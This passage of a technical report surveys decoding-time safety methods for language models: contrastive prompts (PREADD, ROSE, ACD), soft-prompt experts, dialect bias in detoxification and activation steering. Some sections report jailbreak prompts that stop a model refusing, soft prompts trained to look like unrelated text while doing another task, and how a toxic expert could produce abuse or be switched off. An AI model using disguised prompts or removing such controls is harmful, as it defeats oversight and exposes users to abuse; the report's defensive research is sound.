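Most of the backbones so far were plain text predictors, and the concern was that they would continue a harmless prompt with abusive text. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions, and some users ask it outright for something harmful. The unwanted behaviour is then a helpful answer, which may contain no rude words, and the wanted behaviour is usually a refusal.

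A model that follows instructions is also easy to switch between modes. Zhong, Ding and colleagues measured this on Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained on instructions, with 200 harmful questions from the DangerousQA test. The share of harmless answers rose from 25% without a system prompt (a written instruction that comes before the user's message) to 69% with one that asked for safe and respectful answers. If a few written sentences can change a model's answers this much, a program can build its contrast from written prompts without training, so a learned prompt is worth having only if it works better than a written one.

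### Contrast from written prompts

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, used a written sentence as the anti-expert. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the text alone (P_gen) and once with the sentence in front (P_prefix). The program then scores each token v by

log P_gen(v) + α · [log P_prefix(v) − log P_gen(v)]

A positive α steers generation towards the sentence, and a negative α steers it away. At α = −1, the probabilities are proportional to P_gen² / P_prefix. This is the rule DExperts uses with only an anti-expert and a control strength of 1, except that a sentence replaces the fine-tuned model.

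Pei and colleagues tested the method on OPT-6.7B, which is still a plain text predictor rather than a chat model. Their prefix is a sentence that describes the following text as threatening, obscene or full of stereotypes. A second version uses a different prefix for each prompt, chosen as the most similar sentence in a bank of 1,000 toxic ones. The table gives the average Perspective score of the continuations for 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and for its 1,000 most toxic prompts. FUDGE is an older method that reweights tokens with a small trained classifier.

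| Method | Random prompts | Most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified OPT-6.7B | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Written instruction to avoid toxicity | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| PREADD, fixed sentence | 0.134 | 0.299 |
| PREADD, matched sentence | 0.122 | 0.326 |

The written instruction made the text more toxic, probably because a plain text predictor treats the instruction as text to continue, and the instruction mentions threats and profanity. Subtraction makes use of this weakness, since the prompt only has to make the unwanted style more likely. Crowd workers judged 400 continuations of toxic prompts from each system. They rated 56% of the unmodified model's output toxic, against 44% of PREADD's, but found slightly less of PREADD's output fluent (57% against 62%).

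PREADD also steered sentiment, turning 63% of positive film reviews negative with α = 2, while the same sentence used as an ordinary prompt turned 31%. With trained prefixes, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that adding the difference between a prefix and the plain generator did worse than generating under the prefix. A written sentence may be too weak on its own, so amplifying its effect helps. The amplification raised perplexity from 53.5 to 68.4, and Pei and colleagues warn that text tends to degrade when α is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

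Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, moved the idea to models that follow instructions, and put a written prompt on both sides. One prompt asks for safe answers and the other, the reverse prompt, asks for the opposite. The program picks the token with the highest value of

z_safe − α · z_reverse

where z_safe and z_reverse are the logits under the two prompts. The weights don't sum to one, which makes α hard to compare with the control strengths of other methods. Rearranging helps:

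z_safe − α z_reverse = (1 − α) · [ z_safe + (α / (1 − α)) · (z_safe − z_reverse) ]

For α below 1, the factor in front doesn't affect which token ranks first, so the control strength as DExperts defines it is α / (1 − α). Zhong and colleagues use α = 0.5 for written answers, which gives a strength of 1. The strength rises to 2.3 at α = 0.7 and 9 at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the program ranks tokens by the difference alone, however implausible they are. This explains why results in their sweep improved up to α = 0.7 and got worse at 1.1.

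ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's share of harmless answers on DangerousQA from 69.0% to 76.5%. The largest gain was for Alpaca-13B, from 60.3% to 74.3% on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. On average, general ability did not decline. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.2 points, and Alpaca-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, rose from 37% to 43%.

On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test about responsible behaviour, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8 without contrast and 72.5 with the reverse prompt. Subtracting a nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler gave 71.7, and subtracting the model without any system prompt gave 71.4. Most of the gain on this test therefore comes from exaggerating the effect of the safe prompt and needs nothing harmful on the subtracted side. On the English part of SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, the model scored 60.2 without contrast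 and 60.7 with the reverse prompt. Subtracting the nonsense prompt lowered the score to 59.6, and subtracting the unprompted model lowered it to 55.1.

Zhong and colleagues also compared reverse prompts on CValues and found that the ones that lowered the score most when used directly raised it most when subtracted. This suggests searching for a worse prompt, but the pattern doesn't hold across tests. On DangerousQA, using the reverse prompt directly lowered Alpaca-7B's score by 45 points, and subtracting it raised the score by 7.5. On the unsafe questions of XSTest, the same prompt lowered the score by 13.5 points when used directly and raised it by 11.5 when subtracted.

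### Two soft prompts tuned in opposite directions

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (ACD; Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced both written prompts with soft prompts. A revised version with further comparisons, *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the AAAI conference.

Training starts from 200 instructions that ChatGPT wrote, half harmless and half harmful. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2, whose instruction training had no safety examples, responded to each one with a safe prompt, with an opposite prompt and with no prompt, giving 600 instruction-response pairs. ChatGPT then labelled each response as a refusal or an answer.

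Each soft prompt begins as the embeddings of a written prompt. The safe prompt then learns from a loss with three parts:

L_safe = − E_refused [log P(y_t)] − E_answered [log(1 − P(y_t))] − E_harmless [log P(y_t)]

Here y_t is a response token, which the model predicts from the soft prompt, the instruction and the earlier tokens. The first part makes refusals of harmful requests more likely. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, makes answers to harmful requests less likely. The third rewards normal answers to harmless requests, so that the prompt doesn't learn to refuse everything. The adverse prompt learns in the opposite direction. It is meant to show what the model would write at each step if it ignored the safe instructions, so that the program can subtract it.

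DetoxiGen's training has only something like the first part, since its loss covers toxic comments and nothing else. Here each prompt also sees the other side's examples, much as in the contrastive prefixes of Qian and colleagues. Tuning took less than three minutes per model on one GPU. During generation the program picks the highest value of

logit_safe − α · logit_adverse

with α = 0.5, again a control strength of 1. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety first rises and then falls as α grows.

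Seven models were tested on 100 requests from each of five sets of harmful requests. The score is the harmless rate, the share of responses that ChatGPT judged harmless.

| Model | Written safe prompt alone | Minus no prompt | Minus written opposite prompt | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored 7B | 0.504 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-uncensored 8B | 0.720 | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.986 |
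| Bloom-7B | 0.416 | 0.602 | 0.562 | 0.756 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.726 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.922 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.924 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Average | 0.714 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.924 |

The methods in the middle columns subtract from the output of the written safe prompt, so they need no training, and they achieve two thirds of the improvement. Learning the prompts adds the last third, which roughly halves the average share of harmful responses, from 14.6% to 7.6%. Most of this gain comes from models with little or no safety training. For Vicuna and Mistral, the difference between ACD and the best written contrast is at most 0.012, or six responses out of 500.

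The conference version adds two models with thorough safety training, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the written safe prompt alone, they responded harmlessly to 597 of 600 requests, and ACD corrected the other three responses. In four of the six comparisons the score was 1.00 both before and after ACD, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a consistent increase across all benchmarks.

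The model has more room for improvement when it is under attack. Under two published jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing, Mistral-7B-Instruct had harmless rates of 0.21 and 0.44 on AdvBench, one of the five sets. ACD raised them to 0.75 and 0.96. Both jailbreaks are older than ACD, so neither was designed to get around it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ACD with training-based methods on the two uncensored models. Fine-tuning on a mixture of safety examples and ordinary instructions gave harmless rates of 0.80 to 0.96, and ACD gave 0.93 to 1.00. SafeDecoding, which contrasts the original model with a safety-tuned copy, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety-tuned copy was not safe enough to provide a strong contrast, because the original model had hardly any safety training.

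### Which of the two prompts does the work

Zhao and colleagues replaced the learned prompts with written ones, or removed them, on the two uncensored models. The next table averages their results over three benchmarks (AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA) and adds the matching figures from the main experiment. Each cell gives the harmless rate for Llama-2, then Llama-3. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

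| Positive side | Nothing subtracted | Minus no prompt | Minus written opposite prompt | Minus learned adverse prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safe prompt | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Learned safe prompt | – | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| No prompt | – | – | – | 0.17 / 0.17 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute ACD's success to the strong contrast between two optimised prompts. The table supports this for Llama-2, where the pair does better than either learned prompt with a written partner. But the two prompts don't contribute equally. With a written safe prompt, replacing the written opposite prompt by the learned adverse one adds only 0.02 for Llama-2 and 0.04 for Llama-3, and subtracting the unprompted model works at least as well. Learning the safe side, against the same written opposite prompt, adds 0.06 and 0.12. On Llama-3, the learned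 safe prompt reaches 0.97 or more whatever the program subtracts. (With 300 responses per cell, differences of about 0.03 could be chance.)

The bottom row uses the same arrangement as DetoxiGen, subtracting a soft-prompted anti-expert from the unmodified model. Surprisingly, its harmless rate was between 0.10 and 0.23 on every benchmark, far below what the written safe prompt achieved without subtraction. The same arrangement worked in the toxicity experiments, both for DetoxiGen and for DExperts without its non-toxic expert.

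A difference in control strength probably isn't the reason. PREADD lowered toxicity at an effective strength of 1 without a positive prompt, and ACD's α = 0.5 is equally strong.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to weak contrast. The uncensored models comply with most harmful requests even without a prompt, so adding the adverse prompt changes little and the two predictions are similar. Alpaca-7B's results fit this explanation, since its harmless rate on DangerousQA was 25% with no system prompt and 24% with the reverse prompt.

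A second explanation, compatible with theirs, is that subtraction can only promote tokens that already have a fair probability on the positive side. Suppose an uncensored model without a prompt opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time, and the adverse prompt changes these to 98% and 0.1%. At a strength of 1, the program ranks tokens by P² / P_adverse. "Sure" scores 0.90² / 0.98 = 0.83 and "Sorry" scores 0.01² / 0.001 = 0.10, so the model complies even though the adverse prompt made a refusal ten times less likely. If a safe prompt supplies the positive side instead, with 60% for "Sure" and 30% for "Sorry", the scores become 0.37 and 90, and the model refuses.

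The generator doesn't need this help in toxicity control, because a web sentence has many harmless continuations, and almost any continuation will do once the program removes the abusive ones. A refusal, however, is one particular kind of response, which an uncensored model has nearly unlearned.

The two tasks may also differ in how the harm is distributed through the text. The harm in an insult lies in a few words, to which a toxicity expert assigns higher probabilities than the generator does, while the harm in a compliant answer is spread over its content. Once the answer has begun, the unprompted model and the adverse prompt probably assign similar probabilities to most of the following words, and where the probabilities match, the subtraction has no effect. If the subtraction makes "Sure" less likely, the next candidate may be another way to start the same answer.

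One could test these explanations by subtracting an adverse prompt from a model that refuses by default, such as Llama-2-7B-chat without a system prompt. If the missing refusals were the problem, a positive prompt should matter much less in that model. Zhao and colleagues ran the ablation only on uncensored models, so an anti-expert alone might still work on some chat models. But their result shows that extending DetoxiGen's method from abuse to harmful requests requires checking what the unsteered model would output instead.

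### Old models, small samples and one judge

A model that refuses every request has a harmless rate of 1, so the score means little without a test of normal use. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared ACD with the written safe prompt on three models, using 100 instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The AlpacaEval win rate is measured against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

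| Model | Win rate, written safe prompt | Win rate, ACD | Truthful, written safe prompt | Truthful, ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored 7B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-uncensored 8B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The ACD paper concludes that ACD has no significant effect on general tasks, but 100 instructions are too few to tell whether a drop like Guanaco's from 0.92 to 0.85 is noise or a real loss. Ordinary instructions are also a poor test of how a model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest contains 250 prompts of this kind, but ACD's experiments don't include them, and the ROSE results on XSTest cover only its 200 unsafe prompts. Neither paper therefore shows how many innocent users would get a refusal.

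ChatGPT wrote ACD's training instructions, labelled the training responses and judged the final ones. If its standard for harm is unusual, the prompts could learn that standard and score well by it. Two findings reduce this concern. Human raters compared Alpaca-7B's DangerousQA answers with and without ROSE, and largely agreed with ChatGPT about which were better. And when Zhao and colleagues took the 600 training responses from other models, harmless rates stayed between 0.90 and 1.00, so the prompts hadn't just learned one model's way of refusing.

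The choice of models is the larger limitation. The newest are from the Llama 3 generation of 2024, and the largest has 13 billion weights in the ACD experiments and 20 billion in the ROSE experiments. None is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In a reasoning model, the correction would also apply to the intermediate steps, where an unhelpful change to a few hundred tokens could spoil the answer to a legitimate question. The strongest results come from models without safety training. On Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a written prompt already solved the benchmarks, so only harder tests could show whether learned prompts add anything.

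### Putting the contrast into training

Contrast can also shape a soft prompt during training, as it did for Qian and colleagues' prefixes. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues use this approach in *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) to address hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. Others address hallucination by using contrast during decoding. *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (2024) contrasts two kinds of written prompt, and Sheng, Hu and colleagues build a factually weaker model to contrast against in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*.

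The soft prompt of Siddiqui and colleagues learns from 8,600 questions, each with a correct answer f and a false one h. The loss is

L_contrast = (1 − μ) · CE(a) + μ · CE(f) − λ · CE(h) + β · KL

CE is the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens, and a is an admission of ignorance such as "I don't know". The weight μ grows during training, so the prompt first learns to abstain and later to answer. The minus sign before CE(h) makes false answers less likely. Unlike ACD's unlikelihood loss, which flattens out once an answer is improbable, this term rewards lowering the probability without limit. The KL term counteracts that by keeping the predictions close to those of the unprompted model. A second loss, on 27,000 trivia questions, preserves the ability to answer correctly.

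Each of the 8,600 questions has both "I don't know" and the correct answer as targets, whether or not the model knows the answer. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the prompt to make the model abstain only when it doesn't know.

Siddiqui and colleagues trained prompts for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Their F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + a), where c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, so an abstention is penalized half as much as a mistake. One written method told the model to admit ignorance, another added an emotional appeal, and a third asked for a step-by-step plan. The table shows the best of the three for each test.

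| Test | Gemma, no prompt | Gemma, best written | Gemma, soft prompt | Llama, no prompt | Llama, best written | Llama, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 38.8 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.1 | 27.9 | 31.8 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 25.4 |
| WebQuestions | 56.4 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| MedHallu | 30.4 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 28.7 | 20.7 |
| SimpleQA | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

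The soft prompt did better in nine of ten comparisons, but mostly by very little. On 217 TruthfulQA questions, Gemma's soft prompt produced one more correct answer and four fewer false ones. The clearest gain over the unprompted model was on WebQuestions, where Llama's false answers fell from 52% to 41%, but the written request for a plan did almost as well. On HaluEval and SimpleQA, Llama gave slightly more false answers and almost stopped abstaining, the opposite of one of the method's aims.

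Siddiqui and colleagues say that each test except TruthfulQA used the same 500 questions for every method, but the SimpleQA results don't fit this. The soft prompt's rate of 86.33% false answers is impossible with 500 questions but possible with 300, while the unprompted Gemma's 87.20% is possible only with the larger of those two samples. The two systems apparently weren't tested on the same set of questions, which matters because their scores are only about one point apart.

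The ablation is more informative about the effect of the contrastive loss, L_contrast. Training the same prompt for Gemma without this loss, on correct trivia answers alone, gave an F-score of 28.4 on TruthfulQA, below the 31.1 of the model with no prompt. Adding the loss raised the score to 31.8. The two trained prompts differ by seven correct answers, so the comparison needs repeating on a larger test.

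Siddiqui and colleagues compared soft prompts with written prompts on the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, which have had no training in following instructions. A written request to admit ignorance may therefore have little effect on them, a problem PREADD already illustrated. A soft prompt doesn't depend on instruction-following ability. Repeating the comparison on the instruction-tuned versions would show whether the soft prompt still has an advantage when the model can follow the written one.

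## Where such experts fail as behavioural controls

### Labels that penalise dialect and identity

A toxicity expert learns from comments that annotators marked as toxic, and those labels depend on more than whether a comment is abusive. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways the labels go wrong. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because so much abuse targets minorities, harmless words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments.

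Xu and colleagues measured the consequences on GPT-2 Medium, using the same Jigsaw comments that DExperts and DetoxiGen learn from. They tested DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten samples. For the first three, they compared perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, harmless tweets in African-American English, and tweets that mention a minority identity. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. GeDi widened the gap between dialects as the control strength increased. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English in the unmodified model, and almost 400 times under GeDi's strongest setting. Crowd workers also found that all the steered models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

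GeDi is the closest of these methods to DetoxiGen, since it also reweights each token using another model's predictions. The study did not include soft prompts, but Xu and colleagues expect prompts to show the same bias because it comes from the labels. A rough calculation suggests that DetoxiGen would be sensitive to it. By Bayes' rule, for any word,

P(word | toxic) / P(word) = P(toxic | word) / P(toxic)

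where P(word) is the share of comments that contain the word. In the two sets that DExperts uses, 10.2% of the comments are toxic. If annotators marked 12.3% of the comments containing "Muslim" as toxic, the word would be 1.2 times as common in toxic comments as in the two sets together. At α = 5, DetoxiGen removes a token when the expert's probability is 1.2 times the generator's. The two ratios are not the same thing, because the expert's predictions depend on context and DetoxiGen compares them with the generator's predictions, not with an average comment. Still, a small imbalance in the labels could be enough to remove a harmless word.

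Adding a non-toxic expert, as DExperts does, would not solve this, because the same labels decide which comments each expert learns from. A second soft prompt trained on harmless comments about the same minorities would be more promising, because mentions of them would largely cancel out. Fixing the dialect problem would still require annotators who know the dialect.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that detoxification can also create biases that the original model did not have. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-weight model on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores. Without this filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic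 Americans had a lower loss than those about European Americans before filtering, but had the largest increase after it.

Human raters agreed that detoxification made the text less toxic on average. But when text from a strongly detoxified model still had a Perspective score above 0.75, the raters found most of it harmless. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Past a certain point, then, a method can lower its score further just by avoiding such words.

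Perspective also exaggerated the difference between dialects. After the strictest filtering, it gave a toxicity probability of 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, which is no clear difference with 100 samples per dialect.

Measuring this bias in DetoxiGen would need a test other than perplexity, which can both understate and overstate the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter which accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. With ε = 1% and n = 100, the limit is only 0.046, even if the filter rejects every text about women. Perplexity can overstate the damage in DetoxiGen because removed tokens get a probability of zero, so one removed word makes the perplexity of a whole tweet infinite.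 A better test would count how many words DetoxiGen removes in each dialect when it runs on Xu and colleagues' paired tweets.

DetoxiGen has the advantage that its labels are easy to replace. Members of a forum who use a reclaimed slur among themselves could label the forum's comments and train an expert that does not treat the word as toxic. But they would also need labelled examples of their own harmless speech to check the result, and a general benchmark does not include those.

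### Harm that depends on the conversation

A reply can endorse abuse without containing any rude words. In one test conversation, a user wrote "i'll kill them again" and a model that had been steered towards safe replies answered "Sounds like fun". RealToxicityPrompts cannot detect this harm, because it scores each continuation without the text before it.

Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, try to stop a chatbot from supporting offensive remarks without making it argue with harmless ones. They train prefixes for DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations. Each prefix has ten vectors at every layer. One pair of prefixes models offensive and inoffensive replies, and a second pair, the meta prefixes, models acceptable and unacceptable stances. A stance is unacceptable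 only if the user's remark is offensive and the reply supports it.

The frozen model first reads the remark together with the acceptable meta prefix and produces a new prefix suited to that remark. The program adds this to the prefix for inoffensive replies, number by number, and the model writes its answer under the sum. The training loss is

L = 0.5 L_LM + 0.3 L_s + 0.4 L_c

L_s = max(0.8 − d_s, 0)², for offensive remarks only

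L_c = max(0.8 − d_c, 0)²

L_LM is the usual next-token loss. For an offensive remark, d_s is the distance between the prefixes that the two meta prefixes produce, so L_s pushes the acceptable and unacceptable stances apart. d_c is the distance between the average prefix for offensive remarks and the average prefix for harmless ones, both produced from the acceptable meta prefix, so L_c makes the model treat the two kinds of remark differently without a separate classifier.

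The table gives average scores on 300 test conversations with ten replies each. An automatic classifier estimated how far each reply supported the user's remark, and Perspective scored the reply itself.

| Method | Support for offensive remarks | Support for harmless remarks | Toxicity of the reply | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified DialoGPT | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.156 | 110 |
| Ordinary prefix | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.158 | 162 |
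| Contrastive prefixes | 0.324 | 0.355 | 0.157 | 184 |
| Classifier, then prefixes | 0.315 | 0.403 | 0.173 | 159 |
| Stance-aware prefixes | 0.225 | 0.262 | 0.157 | 157 |

The ordinary and contrastive prefixes were trained on replies labelled safe or unsafe, and replies that supported an offensive remark were labelled unsafe. The prefixes still made the model more supportive of offensive remarks, while its toxicity score barely changed. Part of the reason may be that Qian and Yan left neutral replies out of the prefixes' training data. Replies that rejected an offensive remark also became more common, and neutral replies became rarer, so the prefixes may have taught the model to support or reject remarks instead of staying neutral. The version that first classifies the remark was limited by its classifier, which was right 78.7% of the time.

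The stance-aware prefixes reduced support for offensive remarks by 11% compared with the unmodified model and left support for harmless ones unchanged. This is the right pattern, but the reduction is small, and perplexity rose by 42%. The replies also did not become less toxic. Qian and Yan note that their method does not cover sarcasm or indirect insults.

DetoxiGen's expert is poorly suited to stopping a chatbot from agreeing with offensive remarks, because it was trained on individual comments without the remarks they answered. An expert trained on replies that support offensive remarks would be better suited. But if it also favoured agreement after harmless remarks, subtracting its predictions would make the chatbot disagree too often in ordinary conversation. To avoid this, the program would have to raise α only when the user's remark is offensive, which would again require a classifier.

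### Vectors that cannot be read

Someone who receives a soft prompt as a file has no direct way to see what it does. People usually try to interpret it by looking up the vocabulary words whose embeddings are closest to each virtual token. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest words often had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not produce such groups, so the virtual tokens had learned something word-like. But the words made little sense when read in order. In prompts with 100 virtual tokens, several often had the same nearest neighbours, which suggests either that the prompt had more capacity than it needed or that it was difficult to store information at a particular position.

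The nearest words can also be actively misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to perform one task while resembling a text about something else. They used GPT-2 Large, which is also one of DetoxiGen's backbones, and added a distance penalty to the ordinary loss:

L′(P) = L(P) + γ · ‖P − E‖² / p

E contains the embeddings of the chosen text, p is the number of virtual tokens, and γ was 0.01. Training started from E, and the penalty kept the prompt close to it. The 62 chosen texts were random sentences from The Pile and instructions for unrelated tasks.

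On film reviews, prompts trained this way classified sentiment with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the penalty, and their nearest words had a 98.1% overlap with the chosen text. Three other classification tasks gave similar results, with overlaps of at least 94%. On the hardest task, sorting questions by the type of answer they require, accuracy was 86.0% with the penalty and 88.0% without it, and the overlap was 86.1%. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. The match was poor at four tokens, but a prompt as long as DetoxiGen's is probably more than long enough to disguise what it does.

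A soft prompt can decode to misleading text because many different vectors have the same nearest word, so a virtual token can move among them without changing how it decodes. Khashabi and colleagues had to search for such prompts deliberately, so their result does not show that ordinary training produces them. Still, a harmless-looking decoding is no evidence that a stranger's soft prompt is harmless.

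The behaviour of an expert is easier to inspect than its vectors. A program can run the expert and the generator over a fixed collection of ordinary texts and list the words with the highest ratio P_exp / P_gen. If "Muslim" or "gay" is near the top, the bias is visible before the expert steers anyone's text. This is a practical advantage of using the prompt as a separate expert, because the comparison identifies each word the correction would suppress. The wording of a written instruction reveals its effect less precisely. For example, Pei and colleagues' request to avoid toxicity made a plain text predictor more toxic.

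### One prompt for one checkpoint

A soft prompt is tied to the checkpoint (the saved version of a model's weights) that it was trained with, because its numbers only have an effect through those weights. Its vectors may not even fit a different model, since those for GPT-2 Large contain 1,280 numbers and those for Llama-2 7B contain 4,096. After an update to the same model, the old soft prompt would still load but might no longer imitate abuse. The failure could go unnoticed, because an expert whose predictions have drifted towards the generator's produces a weak correction and no error message.

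An expert's predictions can steer a different model even if its soft-prompt vectors don't work in that model. An old backbone with its soft prompt could steer a newer generator, like the mixed pairs that Niu and colleagues tested, but the backbone would have to stay in memory and would probably work less well than a new expert. The detoxifying text that Lu and colleagues produce with UniDetox is more portable, but each model has to be fine-tuned on it.

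For DetoxiGen, the simplest way to handle a model update is to retrain the prompt. On Llama-2 7B, one pass over the 160,000 toxic comments takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 39 minutes on the idealised GPU used in this report's estimates. The longer schedule used by Lester and colleagues would make six passes and take about four hours. Real training would be slower, but it would still be a small job compared with updating the model itself.

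Checking the new expert may take more effort than training it. Repeating the sweep of α from 1 to 9 on 1,000 prompts, with 25 continuations each, produces 225,000 texts to score. After Perspective closes, scoring them will require another classifier. The checks for dialect and identity terms also need repeating, because the new backbone makes different predictions. A quick first test is to measure the old prompt's loss on held-out toxic comments before and after the update. If the loss hardly changes, the old prompt probably still works as an expert, though α may need adjusting.

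An operator who runs an open-weight model can choose when to update it, and can retrain the expert first. Someone who depends on a hosted model may get no warning before it changes.

### A control outside the weights

DetoxiGen leaves the generator unchanged, so whoever runs the program can switch the control off. Anyone with the toxicity expert could also use it to produce toxic text.

Qian and Yan's method uses only the safe prefixes after training, so they advise discarding the ones that model offensive replies and unacceptable stances. DetoxiGen needs its toxic expert for every word it generates, so that expert cannot be discarded. Its file therefore needs the same protection as other dangerous material, but it is smaller than a megabyte and easy to copy.

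Whether users can disable the expert depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs DetoxiGen on its own servers can keep users from accessing or disabling it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the control protects only people who choose to keep it. A method that changes the weights, such as UniDetox, is harder to remove by accident and takes more effort to remove deliberately, but someone with the weights and a GPU can still do so by fine-tuning them again.

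### Damage to other abilities

Most recent evidence on the side effects of steering comes from a different technique. Activation steering adds a vector v to the model's internal activations h while it generates:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. Like DetoxiGen, steering with v leaves the weights frozen and has an adjustable strength, but it needs only one pass per token and no second KV cache.

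*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights express a given concept. The methods include written instructions, LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not soft prompts or subtracting an expert's predictions, so any lesson for DetoxiGen is by analogy. The next table shows four of the methods on the smaller model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how relevant and fluent it was. The columns show changes from the unsteered model, and "other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

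| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, composed by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR (learned activation steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
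| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR has the strongest effect, but its answers are less relevant. DiffMean does worse than the written instruction in every column. Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method beat the written instruction on strength, on either model, without doing more damage on a broader measure. That measure averages eleven side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They also found that a change of language usually weakened the concept less than it weakened the quality of the answer, so a check in English can miss much of the damage.

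LoRA is the best guide here to what a soft prompt might do, because it also learns from examples with the backbone frozen. But the task, forcing a concept into every answer, is very different from detoxification. It makes some answers less relevant, whereas removing abusive words from a web sentence usually leaves its topic unchanged. The closest figure for subtracting a toxic model comes from the UniDetox experiments, where DExperts without its non-toxic expert lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-2 7B and Falcon-7B by at most two points. DetoxiGen trains its expert differently and uses another decoding rule, so it could do better or worse.

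Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found much greater damage. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of famous people. Average relevance was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received written prompts, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages may exaggerate the problem, because the experiments covered strengths from 1 to 20 and quality approached zero at the highest ones. As steering strength increased, the intended behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded.

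Results also depended on the type of behaviour. Activation steering did slightly better than written prompts on the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak explain that a vector can strengthen an existing tendency but is poor at supplying facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Abuse is more a tendency than a body of facts, so it should be among the easier targets. Soft prompts seem to have a similar limit, since they mostly select from what the backbone has already learned.

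Activation steering may cause this damage partly because it usually pushes equally hard at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a written prompt changes a model's activations during generation, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Its A-PSR method is designed to imitate this pattern, using a small learned function to set the steering strength for each token. DetoxiGen's correction also varies from token to token, which should make it gentler than a constant vector, although its narrow cutoff works against this.

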